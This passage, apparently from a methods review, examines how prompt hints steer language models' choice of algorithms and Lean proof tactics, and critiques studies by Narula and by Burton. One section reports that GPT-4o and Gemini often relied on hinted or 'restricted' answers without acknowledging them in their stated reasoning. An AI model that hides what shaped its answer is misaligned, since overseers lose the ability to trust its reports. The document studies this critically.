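One remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. Five arms form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real effects. *evalci* applies Holm's procedure, among others, to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Each comparison has a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

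One of Narula and colleagues' main measures is the largest gap between any two wordings of the same type of cue, and they count a gap above 15 points as steering. They ran each wording five times on each model they accessed through an API. If the classifier labels all five runs for both wordings, a single different output creates a 20-point gap, which is enough to count as steering.

The 50-point figure would be the wrong benchmark for most of their data, though, because it assumes the model is evenly split between two choices, which is the worst case. If the model makes one of the choices only 10 percent of the time, the average gap between two arms of five samples drops from 24.6 to 13 points, and if it always makes the same choice, the gap is zero. In most of their experiments, all five runs produced the same kind of algorithm, so chance cannot account for most of the large gaps they report.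 Chance is a more serious concern in the minority of cases where the runs disagreed.

### Errors in the labels

An algorithm is harder to identify than an induction variable. Narula and colleagues' classifier assigns each program to a family of algorithms based on its structure, such as its loops, recursion and data structures, or labels it "unknown" if no family fits well enough. In a check of 100 programs, its labels were 87 percent accurate, ranging from about 82 percent for programs that evaluate arithmetic expressions to about 95 percent for programs that visit every node of a tree.

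Random classification errors make effects look smaller. If there are two possible labels and the classifier mislabels 13 percent of the outputs in each class, a true rise from 50 to 65 percent appears as a rise from 50 to 61 percent. Detecting it then takes about 310 samples per arm instead of 170.

Errors that depend on the hint are worse, because they can make a hint appear to change the choice of algorithm when it doesn't. Suppose half the programs use dynamic programming whether or not the prompt recommends it, and the classifier recognizes all of them. It also mislabels some of the other programs as dynamic programming: 5 percent without the hint, and 20 percent with it, because the hint leads the model to name its variables `dp`. The measured rate is 52.5 percent without the hint and 60 percent with it.

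To correct for this, the experimenter can check a sample of labels by hand in each arm. If the classifier recognizes a share s of the programs that use the algorithm and wrongly includes a share f of those that don't, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives 50 percent in both arms. A single accuracy figure for all arms together, like the 87 percent above, is not enough for this correction.

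Narula and colleagues put their classifier noise at about 5 points, which seems to contradict the 24.6 points calculated above. But the two figures measure different things. Narula and colleagues start from the 13 percent error rate and calculate a standard error, the typical size of a random deviation, for the 35 outputs that they usually have per cue when they pool all their model configurations:

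√(0.13 × 0.87 / 35) = 5.7 points

With 40 outputs, as in the follow-up runs, the formula gives 5.3 points. It accounts for mislabeling but not for variation between runs of the same prompt. It also uses seven or eight times as many outputs as the example with five per arm. With 35 independent outputs per arm and a true rate of 50 percent in both, variation between runs alone would produce an average gap of 9.5 points between arms. The 5-point floor therefore underestimates the total noise, especially for results from a single model with five runs.

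Their power calculation is more informative. With 35 outputs per arm, the experiment had a 25 percent chance of detecting a 15-point rise from a starting rate of 50 percent, and a 39 percent chance of detecting a 15-point shift from 10 or 90 percent. They acknowledge that it was underpowered for such effects, but argue that this does not explain the repeated shifts of 40 to 90 points.

### Variation at temperature zero

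Repeated samples are usually needed even at temperature zero, because outputs can still vary. Narula and colleagues tested 5,674 combinations of model, task and cue through APIs at temperature zero, usually with five runs each. In 936 combinations (16.5 percent), the runs produced more than one family of algorithms. The figure is 21.1 percent if "unknown" counts as a separate label.

The true share of combinations that can vary is probably higher, since five runs often miss a rare alternative. If a model uses a second algorithm one time in ten, five runs have a 59 percent chance of all looking the same.

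Much of this variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is lost next to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Scoring a single token takes a vast number of additions, and doing them in a different order can change the score slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one scores higher. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two outputs can then diverge completely.

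*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a tie between two words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run with the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The researchers tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy on that set did not vary.

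Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions between identical requests to the timing of parallel computations on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this explanation. The company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. They argue that the order changes mainly because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different scores.

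Yuan and colleagues' data are compatible with this account, since batch size was one of the things they varied. Thinking Machines Lab also tested its explanation by asking a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

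Some serving software now offers deterministic inference as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt the new routines for it. These routines can be slower than the standard ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job took 26 seconds with the standard routines and 42 seconds with the improved version of the lab's own routines.

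Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes the sampling reproducible but not the scores, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, so it doesn't solve the problem on its own. Users of commercial models often can't control the sampling or the scores, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for these newer models too.

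In a hint experiment, temperature zero also hides any effect that does not change the top token, as the escalation example showed. If the server is fully deterministic, the 170th output is a copy of the first, so repeating the prompt adds no information. Sampling enough times at the temperature people actually use gives a better estimate of what the hint does in practice.

Noise from serving persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but almost none near 0 or 1. This complicates hint experiments, because a modest hint can also have the most effect when two approaches are about equally likely.

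### Comparing outputs in pairs

Learning how a hint works in general requires testing it on many problems. Problems differ widely in which approach suits them, and these differences can hide the hint's effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers comparing two models calculate the difference on each question before averaging. The same method works for comparing two versions of a prompt.

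Suppose 100 problems each get one output with the hint and one without, and approach A appears in 60 outputs with the hint and 50 without it. If the two sets of outputs came from different problems, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 7 points and would not be significant. Because the problems are the same, the experimenter can also count how many changed approach. Suppose 12 switched to A with the hint, 2 switched away from A, and 86 stayed the same. If the hint had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time, so this is good evidence that the hint had an effect. If 30 problems had switched to A and 20 away from it, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 20 percent of the time by chance.

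Outputs for the same problem tend to resemble each other, so ten outputs for each of 17 problems contain less information about problems in general than one output for each of 170 problems. If the correlation between outputs for the same problem is 0.5, the 170 outputs from 17 problems give about as much information as 31 independent ones for estimating the rate in one arm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar issue by resampling whole questions, rather than individual versions of a question, when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60 percent too small.

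A set of 170 samples of a single theorem is the right evidence for a claim about that theorem, but it doesn't show that the hint would work on another one.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Even with the same problem in both arms, each output depends on its own random draws. Some researchers remove this source of noise by using the same draws twice. Most of their methods rely on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling in which the randomness is separate from the model's probabilities. For each token i, the program draws a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

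log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the token's probability. This selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. But the program can save the numbers gᵢ, change the prompt and use them again.

Suppose a model is about to name the induction variable, with a 60 percent probability for xs and 40 percent for zs, and the random numbers are 0.2 for xs and 0.5 for zs. Adding each random number to the natural log of its probability gives totals of −0.31 for xs and −0.42 for zs, so the model writes xs, which has the higher total. If a placebo hint leaves the probabilities unchanged, the same random numbers give xs again. If a hint raises the probability of zs to 50 percent, the same random numbers give totals of −0.49 for xs and −0.19 for zs, so the model writes zs instead.

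The trick also guarantees that the model won't switch from one token to another when a change makes the first more likely and the second less likely. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that picks token A when A has a probability of 60 percent and B has 40. If a change raises A to 70 percent and lowers B to 30, the model will pick A again with the same random numbers.

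With two options, using the same random draws for both prompts can save a lot of samples. For the same rise from 50 to 65 percent, many pairs of outputs would differ by chance, in both directions, if the draws were separate. With shared draws, 15 percent of pairs switch to the recommended choice and none switch away from it. About 52 pairs are enough for 80 percent power, compared with 170 samples per arm with separate draws.

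Several research groups have used shared draws. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a way to infer suitable random numbers for an existing text, so that they could generate the version a modified model would have written. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) comes closest to a hint experiment. It generates alternative versions of students' writing by saving the random numbers, changing the model's input and reusing the same numbers.

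The best evidence on the savings comes from *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), which compared different models on the same prompts. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answering computer science questions, using the same random draws for both models reduced the number of samples needed for the same accuracy by 40 percent. The saving was as high as 75 percent for very similar models and essentially zero for very different ones.

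If this carries over to prompts, shared draws should help most with weak hints, which also need the most samples. A strong hint may change the first few words of an output, after which the saved random numbers apply to different contexts. The two outputs may then have little more in common than a pair sampled without shared draws. Sharing draws also requires control over the sampling, and the replay is exact only if the server produces stable scores.

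Shared draws also cannot establish how the hint changed individual outputs. In the example, they suggest that the hint changed 15 percent of the outputs. With separate draws, 32.5 percent of pairs would switch to the recommended choice and 17.5 percent would switch away from it. Both methods give the same steering effect of 15 points, and no experiment can determine which set of individual changes is real, because the model never produces both outputs from one run. Corvelo Benz and colleagues likewise note that the consistency guarantee is an assumption that may not always be appropriate.

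When the choice depends on one token, an experimenter with access to the token probabilities doesn't need to sample. For the append proof, the experimenter could give the model the text up to `apply(induction` and read the probabilities of `xs` and `zs` with and without the hint. This is precise, but it applies only to proofs that begin this way.

Probabilities elsewhere in an output are harder to interpret. Narula and colleagues examined GPT-4o's token probabilities in 15 runs of the Fibonacci task, all of which used the memory-saving algorithm. Words related to matrix exponentiation reached peak probabilities of 76 to 99.9 percent in each of the five runs with the professor cue, but never exceeded 8 percent without it. The cue therefore affected the model without changing which algorithm it used.

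### Can a model's stated reasoning show influence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning reliably mentioned every hint that affected the result, a researcher could read it and skip most of the work above.

*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well out of date, on 100 problems from each of four collections, three in mathematics and one in logic. A hint after each problem gave either the correct answer or a wrong one. Some hints attributed the answer to a respected professor, while others presented it as restricted data left in the prompt by mistake. Some of the professor hints gave the answer as an arithmetic expression with two or four operations instead of a plain number. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

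The table shows the range of acknowledgement rates across the three mathematics collections.

| Hint | GPT-4o, correct hint | GPT-4o, wrong hint | Gemini, correct hint | Gemini, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a professor | 0–4% | 0–2% | 0–11% | 26–63% |
| "Restricted" answer | 0–3% | 1–2% | 1–6% | 9–28% |
| Expression with two operations | 7–26% | 3–21% | 78–92% | 69–89% |
| Expression with four operations | 13–39% | 12–39% | 76–89% | 75–93% |

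Gemini and GPT-4o rarely mentioned a correct answer that the prompt stated outright. Marioriyad and colleagues write that acknowledgement of correct expressions exceeds 80 percent on two of the collections, but this is true only of Gemini. GPT-4o's highest rate was 39 percent. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that making hints more complex makes models more likely to mention them. A simpler explanation may be that a model has to work out an expression before using it, so the calculation appears in its reasoning.

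A hint could improve a model's accuracy even when its responses didn't mention the hint. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 17 of 100 without a hint and 68 when given the correct answer presented as restricted data. Only 3 of its responses acknowledged the hint, so at least 48 of the 51 additional solutions came without acknowledgement. On the logic problems, the "restricted" answers raised accuracy more than the professor's did, yet both models mentioned them in only 1 to 2 percent of responses, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the professor's.

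Acknowledging a hint also did not mean that the hint had helped. On one of the mathematics collections, Gemini mentioned the correct four-operation expressions in 86 percent of its responses, but its accuracy was 92.6 percent with the hints and 92.5 percent without them.

Marioriyad and colleagues calculated accuracy only from responses in the required format, so some of their Gemini results need caution. On the AIME problems, 73 of Gemini's 100 responses had the right format without a hint, but only 35 did when the hint was a wrong answer from a professor. Accuracy fell from 68 to 63 percent by their measure, but the number of correct answers across all 100 problems fell from 50 to 22. An experiment on choices of method would have the same problem if it dropped failed proofs or unclassified programs, because the hint may change which outputs remain.

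All of these hints gave away an answer, while hints in proof and program generation usually suggest a method. A model can copy an answer and skip the work that the problem was meant to require, so an honest account of its reasoning would have to mention the hint. If it follows advice to use induction on xs, it still has to carry out the proof, and the induction is visible whether or not the model mentions the advice. How often models acknowledge hinted answers is therefore weak evidence of how often they would acknowledge a suggested method.

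Acknowledgements alone cannot establish whether a hint influenced a model's choice of method, even if the model acknowledges the hint every time. A model may write "following the hint, I will use induction on xs" in every proof, even though it would have used induction on xs in 90 percent of them without the hint. The hint's effect would then be 10 percentage points, which can be measured only by comparison with runs that omit the hint.

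## Does a proof hint work better as a comment or as a forced first step?

The published evidence doesn't settle this, although one study comes close to asking it. In 2026, Burton had language models prove 244 theorems in Lean, sometimes with a comment recommending a tactic and sometimes with the first tactic already written. One model solved 48 problems with the comments and 55 with a schedule of mostly forced openings. But two more runs of the schedule solved only 44 and 48, so the comments did about as well as an average run with forced openings. (Burton has revised the paper since its first release, and the title and figures changed, so older citations may not match.)

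### The problems and the hints

The theorems are the test set of miniF2F, a benchmark that Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) built from school and competition mathematics. Of the 244 problems, 130 are algebra and number theory exercises from the existing MATH collection, and 80 come from competitions, including 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other 34 are custom additions, 8 of them in an induction category.

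Burton's main model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a small prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. In Burton's runs, the model received a theorem and wrote a whole proof in one go, with no feedback from Lean, so it had no chance to repair a bad first step.

One of Zheng and colleagues' examples shows how much the first step can decide. The theorem is that if a² + b² = 2, then a·b ≤ 1, and a single line of Lean proves it:

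`nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]`

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive the goal by combining inequalities. The brackets supply extra facts, here that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last fact is the important one, because (a − b)² ≥ 0 means that 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2.

One of Burton's hint comments, placed above the theorem, reads "If arithmetic is involved, try norm_num, then linarith or nlinarith." A forced opening instead starts the proof with `nlinarith`, so the model only has to supply the facts. If the opening doesn't suit the theorem, the attempt will probably fail.

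Burton wrote seven such comments and 14 openings. Some openings simplify the goal (`simp`) or do arithmetic (`norm_num`, `ring`, `linarith`), and others introduce variables (`intro`) or split the goal into parts (`constructor`). The schedule has 16 attempts in a fixed order. The first has no hint, the next 14 each have a different forced opening, and the last has only a comment recommending `simp`.

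Two further conditions served as controls. One used a comment at the top of the file to rephrase the general instruction, for example as "Find a formal proof for the following:". The other put an irrelevant comment, such as "approach alpha", before the theorem. Each condition allowed 16 attempts per problem.

| Added to the prompt | Problems solved, out of 244 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant comments | 25 |
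| Nothing | 38 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 38 |
| Hint comments | 48 |
| Schedule of mostly forced openings | 55 |

The model solved as many problems with 16 paraphrases of the instruction as with the same prompt used 16 times, so variety in the prompt isn't enough to raise the score.

The effect of the irrelevant comments is harder to interpret. With them, the model solved 13 fewer problems than with no hint, a drop of a third, even though they contain no advice to follow. With the hint comments, it solved 10 more problems than with no hint and 23 more than with the irrelevant comments. The second figure would better measure the effect of the hints' content if the two kinds of comment differed only in content, but they also differ in length and syntax. The irrelevant ones are two words long and use Lean's ordinary comment syntax, while the hints are full sentences in its documentation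 syntax.

The sample prompts that Xin and colleagues print have a documentation comment directly above the theorem, stating the problem in words. A hint in the same place and format may resemble the model's training data, which could help the model whatever the hint recommends. A placebo in the same format, such as a documentation comment reading "Hint: This lemma belongs to project 58291", would test this. Burton did not include one.

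### Comments against forced openings

The difference between 48 and 55 problems is too small to rank the two forms of hint. The comment-only figure appears to come from a single run. Burton repeated the schedule and the no-hint condition with three random seeds, and the schedule's total varied by 11 problems.

| Seed | No hint | Schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 55 | +17 |
| 2 | 35 | 44 | +9 |
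| 3 | 37 | 48 | +11 |
| Average | 36.7 | 49.0 | +12.3 |

The 55 in the main comparison comes from the first seed, the best of the three. Burton's headline improvement of 45 percent also comes from that seed, and the improvement is 34 percent when calculated from the averages.

The advice also differs between the two arms. A comment can name several tactics and say when to use them, while a forced first step commits the model to one tactic whatever the goal. A fair comparison would give the same advice both ways, for instance "begin with `simp`" as a comment and `simp` as the first line.

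The schedule happens to include a rough version of this comparison, because its last attempt has only a comment. With the first seed, the schedule solved 20 problems that the no-hint run had missed. Burton credits 12 of them to the 14 forced openings together and 8 to that one comment. That is a high yield for a single attempt, and it suggests that much of the schedule's advantage may not depend on forcing the first step, although the format of the comment could again be part of the reason.

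Burton also considered whether the forced tactics were completing the proofs without the model's help. Several of them, such as `aesop` and `nlinarith`, can finish an easy proof alone, so the gains might have come just from trying Lean's automation on every problem. In a slightly different comparison that counted 24 new solutions, the forced opening alone was enough in only 3, and the model added a substantial continuation in the other 21.

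The hints mainly helped the model with problems that other small provers could already solve. Burton graded each problem by how many other runs in the study had solved it. For the first seed, the easy and trivial groups account for 15 of the net gain of 17 problems.

### Is the gain more than luck?

Burton argues that sampling variation can't explain the new solutions. If it did, the schedule's one attempt without a hint should also have found some of them, but it found none.

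But a single attempt without a hint would rarely find anything new. In the no-hint condition, doubling the attempts from 16 to 32 raised the total from 38 to 42 problems, or about one new problem for every four attempts. At that rate, one more attempt has a 78 percent chance of adding nothing. Burton would probably have seen the same result whether or not luck played a part, so the result doesn't rule out sampling variation.

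The paired results are much better evidence. With the first seed, the model solved 35 problems both ways, 20 only with the schedule and 3 only without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 2,000 experiments. All three seeds showed a gain, but its size is very uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval based on the three differences runs from 2 to 23 problems.

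The schedule raised the number of solved problems in this setup. The evidence that the comment alone helps is weaker. The one comment-only run solved 48 problems, compared with 35, 37 and 38 in the three runs without hints. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but one run gives little idea of how much the total would vary.

### A narrow choice of first tactics

According to Burton, a different first line helps so much because the model keeps starting its proofs the same way. To test this, Burton sampled up to 64 proofs of each theorem without hints and recorded the name of the first tactic in each.

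| Different first tactics | Problems, out of 244 |
|---|---|
| One | 120 |
| Two | 69 |
| Three | 34 |
| Four to seven | 21 |

For 49.2 percent of the problems, every recorded proof began with the same tactic. Across all problems, three tactics accounted for 65 percent of the openings: `have` (37 percent), `rw` (14 percent) and `norm_num` (14 percent). Burton also calculated the entropy of each problem's openings, a measure of variety that is zero if the model always makes the same choice. The median was 0.27 bits, the entropy of a problem where 61 of 64 proofs began one way and 3 began another.

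These figures probably overstate the narrowness somewhat. With 64 proofs for each of 244 problems, there should be 15,616 outputs, but the tally covers only 13,159. The gap would make sense if sampling stopped as soon as a problem was solved. The 202 unsolved problems would then account for 12,928 outputs, leaving 231 for the 42 solved ones, or five or six each on average. A problem solved on the first attempt can have only one opening. But even if all 42 solved problems belong in the first row of the table, all 64 proofs would have opened the same way for each of 78 unsolved problems.

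Sampling temperature also affects how varied the openings are. Burton sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while Xin and colleagues used 1. By the softmax formula, a model that picks one of two possible openings 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 91 percent of the time at 0.6. Some of the missing variety might therefore return at a higher temperature without a hint.

Proofs that share a first tactic can still take different approaches. The most common first tactic, `have`, states an intermediate claim and proves it before moving on. Two proofs that begin with `have` can make entirely different claims, and the count misses this variety. Counting can also exaggerate variety. Burton credits the schedule with 15 distinct openings, but one is empty, three start with `simp` and two with `refine`, so there are 11 by the measure used for the model.

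Burton's other sign of narrowness is that the no-hint total stopped rising.

| Attempts per problem | No hint | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

Going from 32 to 64 attempts without hints solved no more problems, which Burton calls the most striking evidence that the model had stopped exploring. But the schedule levelled off in almost the same way, gaining 5 problems between 16 and 64 attempts, compared with 4 without hints. Its advantage hardly grew after the 16th attempt.

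Flat results between 32 and 64 attempts aren't unusual for this model. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the same doubling raised the share of solved problems from 50.0 to 50.7 percent, or about two problems. The share then rose slowly, to 54.9 percent with 3,200 attempts and 60.2 percent with 102,400.

### An unusually low baseline

A more serious difficulty is that Burton's baseline is far below three other reported results for the same model. With 32 attempts and no hints, the model solved 17.2 percent of the benchmark (42 problems) in Burton's test and 50.0 percent (122 problems) in its developers' test. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) measured the model again in *Rewarding the Unlikely* and got 49.2 percent, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) lists it at 48 percent.

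Besides using a lower temperature than the developers, Burton allowed 1,024 tokens per proof instead of 2,048 and gave Lean two minutes to check each proof instead of five. None of these differences seems likely to remove two thirds of the solutions. When He and colleagues trained a version of the same prover on a different set of theorems, 512 tokens were enough for more than 99.5 percent of its outputs.

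The wording or format of the prompt is another possible cause. The developers trained the model with particular instructions at the top of the prompt, and models of this kind can be very sensitive to form. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a related prover had to show that *a* must be 0 if a certain function is even. The prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts when the theorem spelled out what "even" means, but failed all 16 when the theorem first defined a separate term for it.

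Even with the schedule and 64 attempts, the model solved only 60 problems in Burton's setup, about half of what the developers got from 32 attempts without any of Burton's hints. The hints may have partly made up for a problem in the setup, and might do much less without that problem. Xin and colleagues compared two standard instructions, one of which asked for explanatory comments in the proof. With 128 attempts, the model solved 51.6 percent of the problems with that instruction and 50.5 percent with the other, a difference of about three problems. In Burton's setup, changing a comment raised the total from 25 to 48.

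The arms can still be compared, since the problem behind the low baseline presumably affected all of them. But the low baseline makes the size of the gain a poor guide to how much the same hints would help a user with a working setup.

### Why didn't the other models gain?

Burton also ran the schedule on two other provers of the same size, again with 16 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover got worse with it.

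| Seed | Goedel-Prover, no hint | Goedel-Prover, schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| 2 | 102 | 90 | −12 |
| 3 | 101 | 88 | −13 |
| Average | 97.7 | 87.7 | −10.0 |

The confidence interval for this loss runs from 21 problems lost to 1 gained, so the loss is not quite certain. The difference from the first model is much clearer, because the schedule's average effects on the two models differ by 22 problems.

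DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 126 problems without hints and 127 with them. This model writes out its reasoning before the proof, and Burton told it to begin the proof with a certain tactic instead of inserting the tactic for it. The hint was therefore mandatory but not enforced, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a forced first step.

Burton favors an explanation based on training. Goedel-Prover learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating finished proofs. The two DeepSeek models then went through reinforcement learning as well. For each theorem in this stage, Xin and colleagues had the model write 32 proofs, and Lean checked them. A correct proof earned a reward of 1 and any other a reward of 0. The training then made each proof more or less likely according to its advantage:

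advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 32 proofs are correct, each correct proof has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed one about −0.4. An approach that appears in none of the 32 proofs can't receive any reward. Over time the model could come to use only a few openings that usually work, and a forced opening would then make it use an approach it had dropped. This would help Goedel-Prover less because it never narrowed its choices this way.

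Independent evidence suggests that such training can narrow the range of proofs a model produces. In one study, He and colleagues applied the same method to the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 whose only fine-tuning was supervised. On 200 held-out theorems, the new model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts but worse with several hundred. The training had mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely and almost never the rarest correct ones. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they added reinforcement learning to Goedel-Prover. Its success rate rose by 3 points with 32 attempts but by only 0.4 with 3,200, and its use of the tactic `try` more than tripled.

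The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did not close off many useful approaches for the model Burton tested. Xin and colleagues found that this model outscored its predecessor from before reinforcement learning by 1.8 points with 32 attempts and by 2.8 points with 102,400. If many useful approaches had been lost, the predecessor should have caught up as the number of attempts increased.

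Alternatively, the results may reflect how much room each model had to improve. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL started with 38 problems solved, so a varied set of openings could help it solve many easy ones it had missed. The other two provers had already solved most of the easy problems, so forcing their first step would help little and could spoil attempts that would have succeeded.

Burton takes this objection seriously and writes that headroom alone would predict the order of the three results, but it doesn't quite do so. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the highest baseline, at 126, so it should have gained the least, but Goedel-Prover started lower and did worse. The two models received their hints differently, which could explain this, since an instruction leaves a model free to avoid an unsuitable tactic. With only three models and two ways of giving the hint, the data fit either explanation.

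The models' training also overlaps. Lin and colleagues first trained Goedel-Prover on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, and it learned from proofs by its own earlier versions only in later rounds. If reinforcement learning narrowed the range of ways DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL opens a proof, Goedel-Prover may have inherited some of that narrowing. Burton found that Goedel-Prover's no-hint total also stayed flat in one seed, at 90 problems with both 16 and 32 attempts. This can't have been the limit of its ability, because the other two seeds solved over 100 with 16 attempts, but it does show that a total can stay flat without reinforcement learning.

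Burton's strongest argument for the training explanation comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, the version before either kind of fine-tuning. It solved nothing, with or without the schedule, and mostly repeated the theorem or wrote `sorry` in place of a proof. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created the ability to prove theorems and then narrowed it.

Xin and colleagues' results contradict the first half of this claim. The same base model solved 29.7 percent with 128 attempts and three sample proofs in each prompt, so it could write proofs once it had seen what was expected. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model solved 48.2 percent with 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.0 percent. Burton's main model went through both stages of training, but supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement over the base model.

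A better control already exists. Burton writes that the natural next step would be to test a model with only supervised fine-tuning and a lower baseline than Goedel-Prover's. Xin and colleagues released such a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. It differs from the tested model only in lacking the reinforcement learning stage, and it did nearly as well in their tests, so it would have about as much room to improve. If the schedule helped it just as much, narrowing by reinforcement learning could not explain the gain.

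Although DeepSeek-Prover-V2's total was unchanged, Burton adds that the model solved three problems with hints that no model in the study solved without them. Burton calls guidance the only known way to solve these problems within 16 attempts. But Xin and colleagues had already published proofs of two of the three, a 1960 Olympiad problem and the claim that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 for whole numbers. An older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, produced those proofs without Burton's hints. Xin and colleagues don't say how many attempts the proofs took, and it may have been far more than 16.

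### Solved problems and chosen tactics

Burton counts the problems solved but does not report how often the model began with the tactic recommended in a comment, or how often it would have done so without the comment. The 10 additional problems could come from proofs that followed the advice, or from proofs that did not follow it but benefited from the longer prompt or its format.

The measurement would be easy to add because Burton already extracts the first tactic from every no-hint proof, and the same program could process the comment-only run. Repeating the `simp` advice as a forced first step on the same problems would then show how much success changes when every proof follows it.

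The study also provides very little evidence about induction. None of the 14 forced openings is an induction. One of the seven comments suggests it for goals that involve "recursion on naturals", but that comment comes last in the schedule and would first appear at attempt 106, while Burton's longest run stopped at 64. Only 8 of the benchmark's 244 problems are in the induction category, and even those don't always require it. Xin and colleagues print a proof of one of them that begins with `rw` and never uses induction.

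## How far do cues in the prompt move a model's choice of algorithm?

Narula and colleagues collected 46,535 programs, sorted them by algorithm and compared the results under different prompts. Some changes of context switched a model's choice of algorithm completely, while many others had no effect. Burton counted solved theorems, which doesn't measure how often a hint changed the approach.

Narula and colleagues used 11 tasks. Each prompt contained a fixed task and usually one piece of added context, called a cue, that did not name an algorithm, such as "Performance Critical: Execution speed is the top priority." They grouped the cues into 18 channels and tested wording separately, for a total of 19 types of cue. The persona channel, for example, casts the model as a professor, a competitive programmer, a junior developer or a senior engineer, and also has a version with no persona. Most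 of the cues are less direct than the hints in earlier sections, because the model has to infer an algorithm from a priority or a setting.

GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 answered each prompt five times through APIs. The other ten of the 15 model configurations ran locally and answered each prompt once. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The classifier described earlier sorted the programs into families using their syntax trees, which represent the code's structure.

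### Five ways to compute a Fibonacci number

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, starting from 0 and 1. At least five algorithms compute them correctly, but the amount of computation they need varies widely.

| Algorithm | Method | Work for number 36 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recursion | Recomputes both earlier numbers every time | 48,315,633 function calls | Grows with n |
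| Recursion with stored results | Saves each number after computing it once | 35 additions | Grows with n |
| Table | Fills in every number from the start | 35 additions | Grows with n |
| Memory-saving loop | Keeps only the last two numbers | 35 additions | Fixed |
| Matrix exponentiation | Repeatedly squares a 2×2 matrix | 6 matrix multiplications | Fixed |

Matrix exponentiation can compute the nth Fibonacci number because the powers of a certain matrix contain the Fibonacci numbers. Five squarings give the 32nd power, and multiplying that by the 4th gives the 36th. This saves few steps when n is small, but doubling n adds only one squaring.

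All five algorithms would pass a test that stops at the 20th Fibonacci number, where plain recursion needs only 21,891 calls. Plain recursion would need more than 10²¹ calls for the 100th.

Narula and colleagues also ran the programs with 36 as the input and a one-second limit. Of the programs labeled as plain recursion, 92 percent finished in time, compared with 50 percent of those labeled as recursion with stored results. This is odd because plain recursion would make 48 million calls, which would normally take Python several seconds. The classifier may have confused the two families, since adding a single line above a recursive function can make it store its results.

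### The effect of a stated priority

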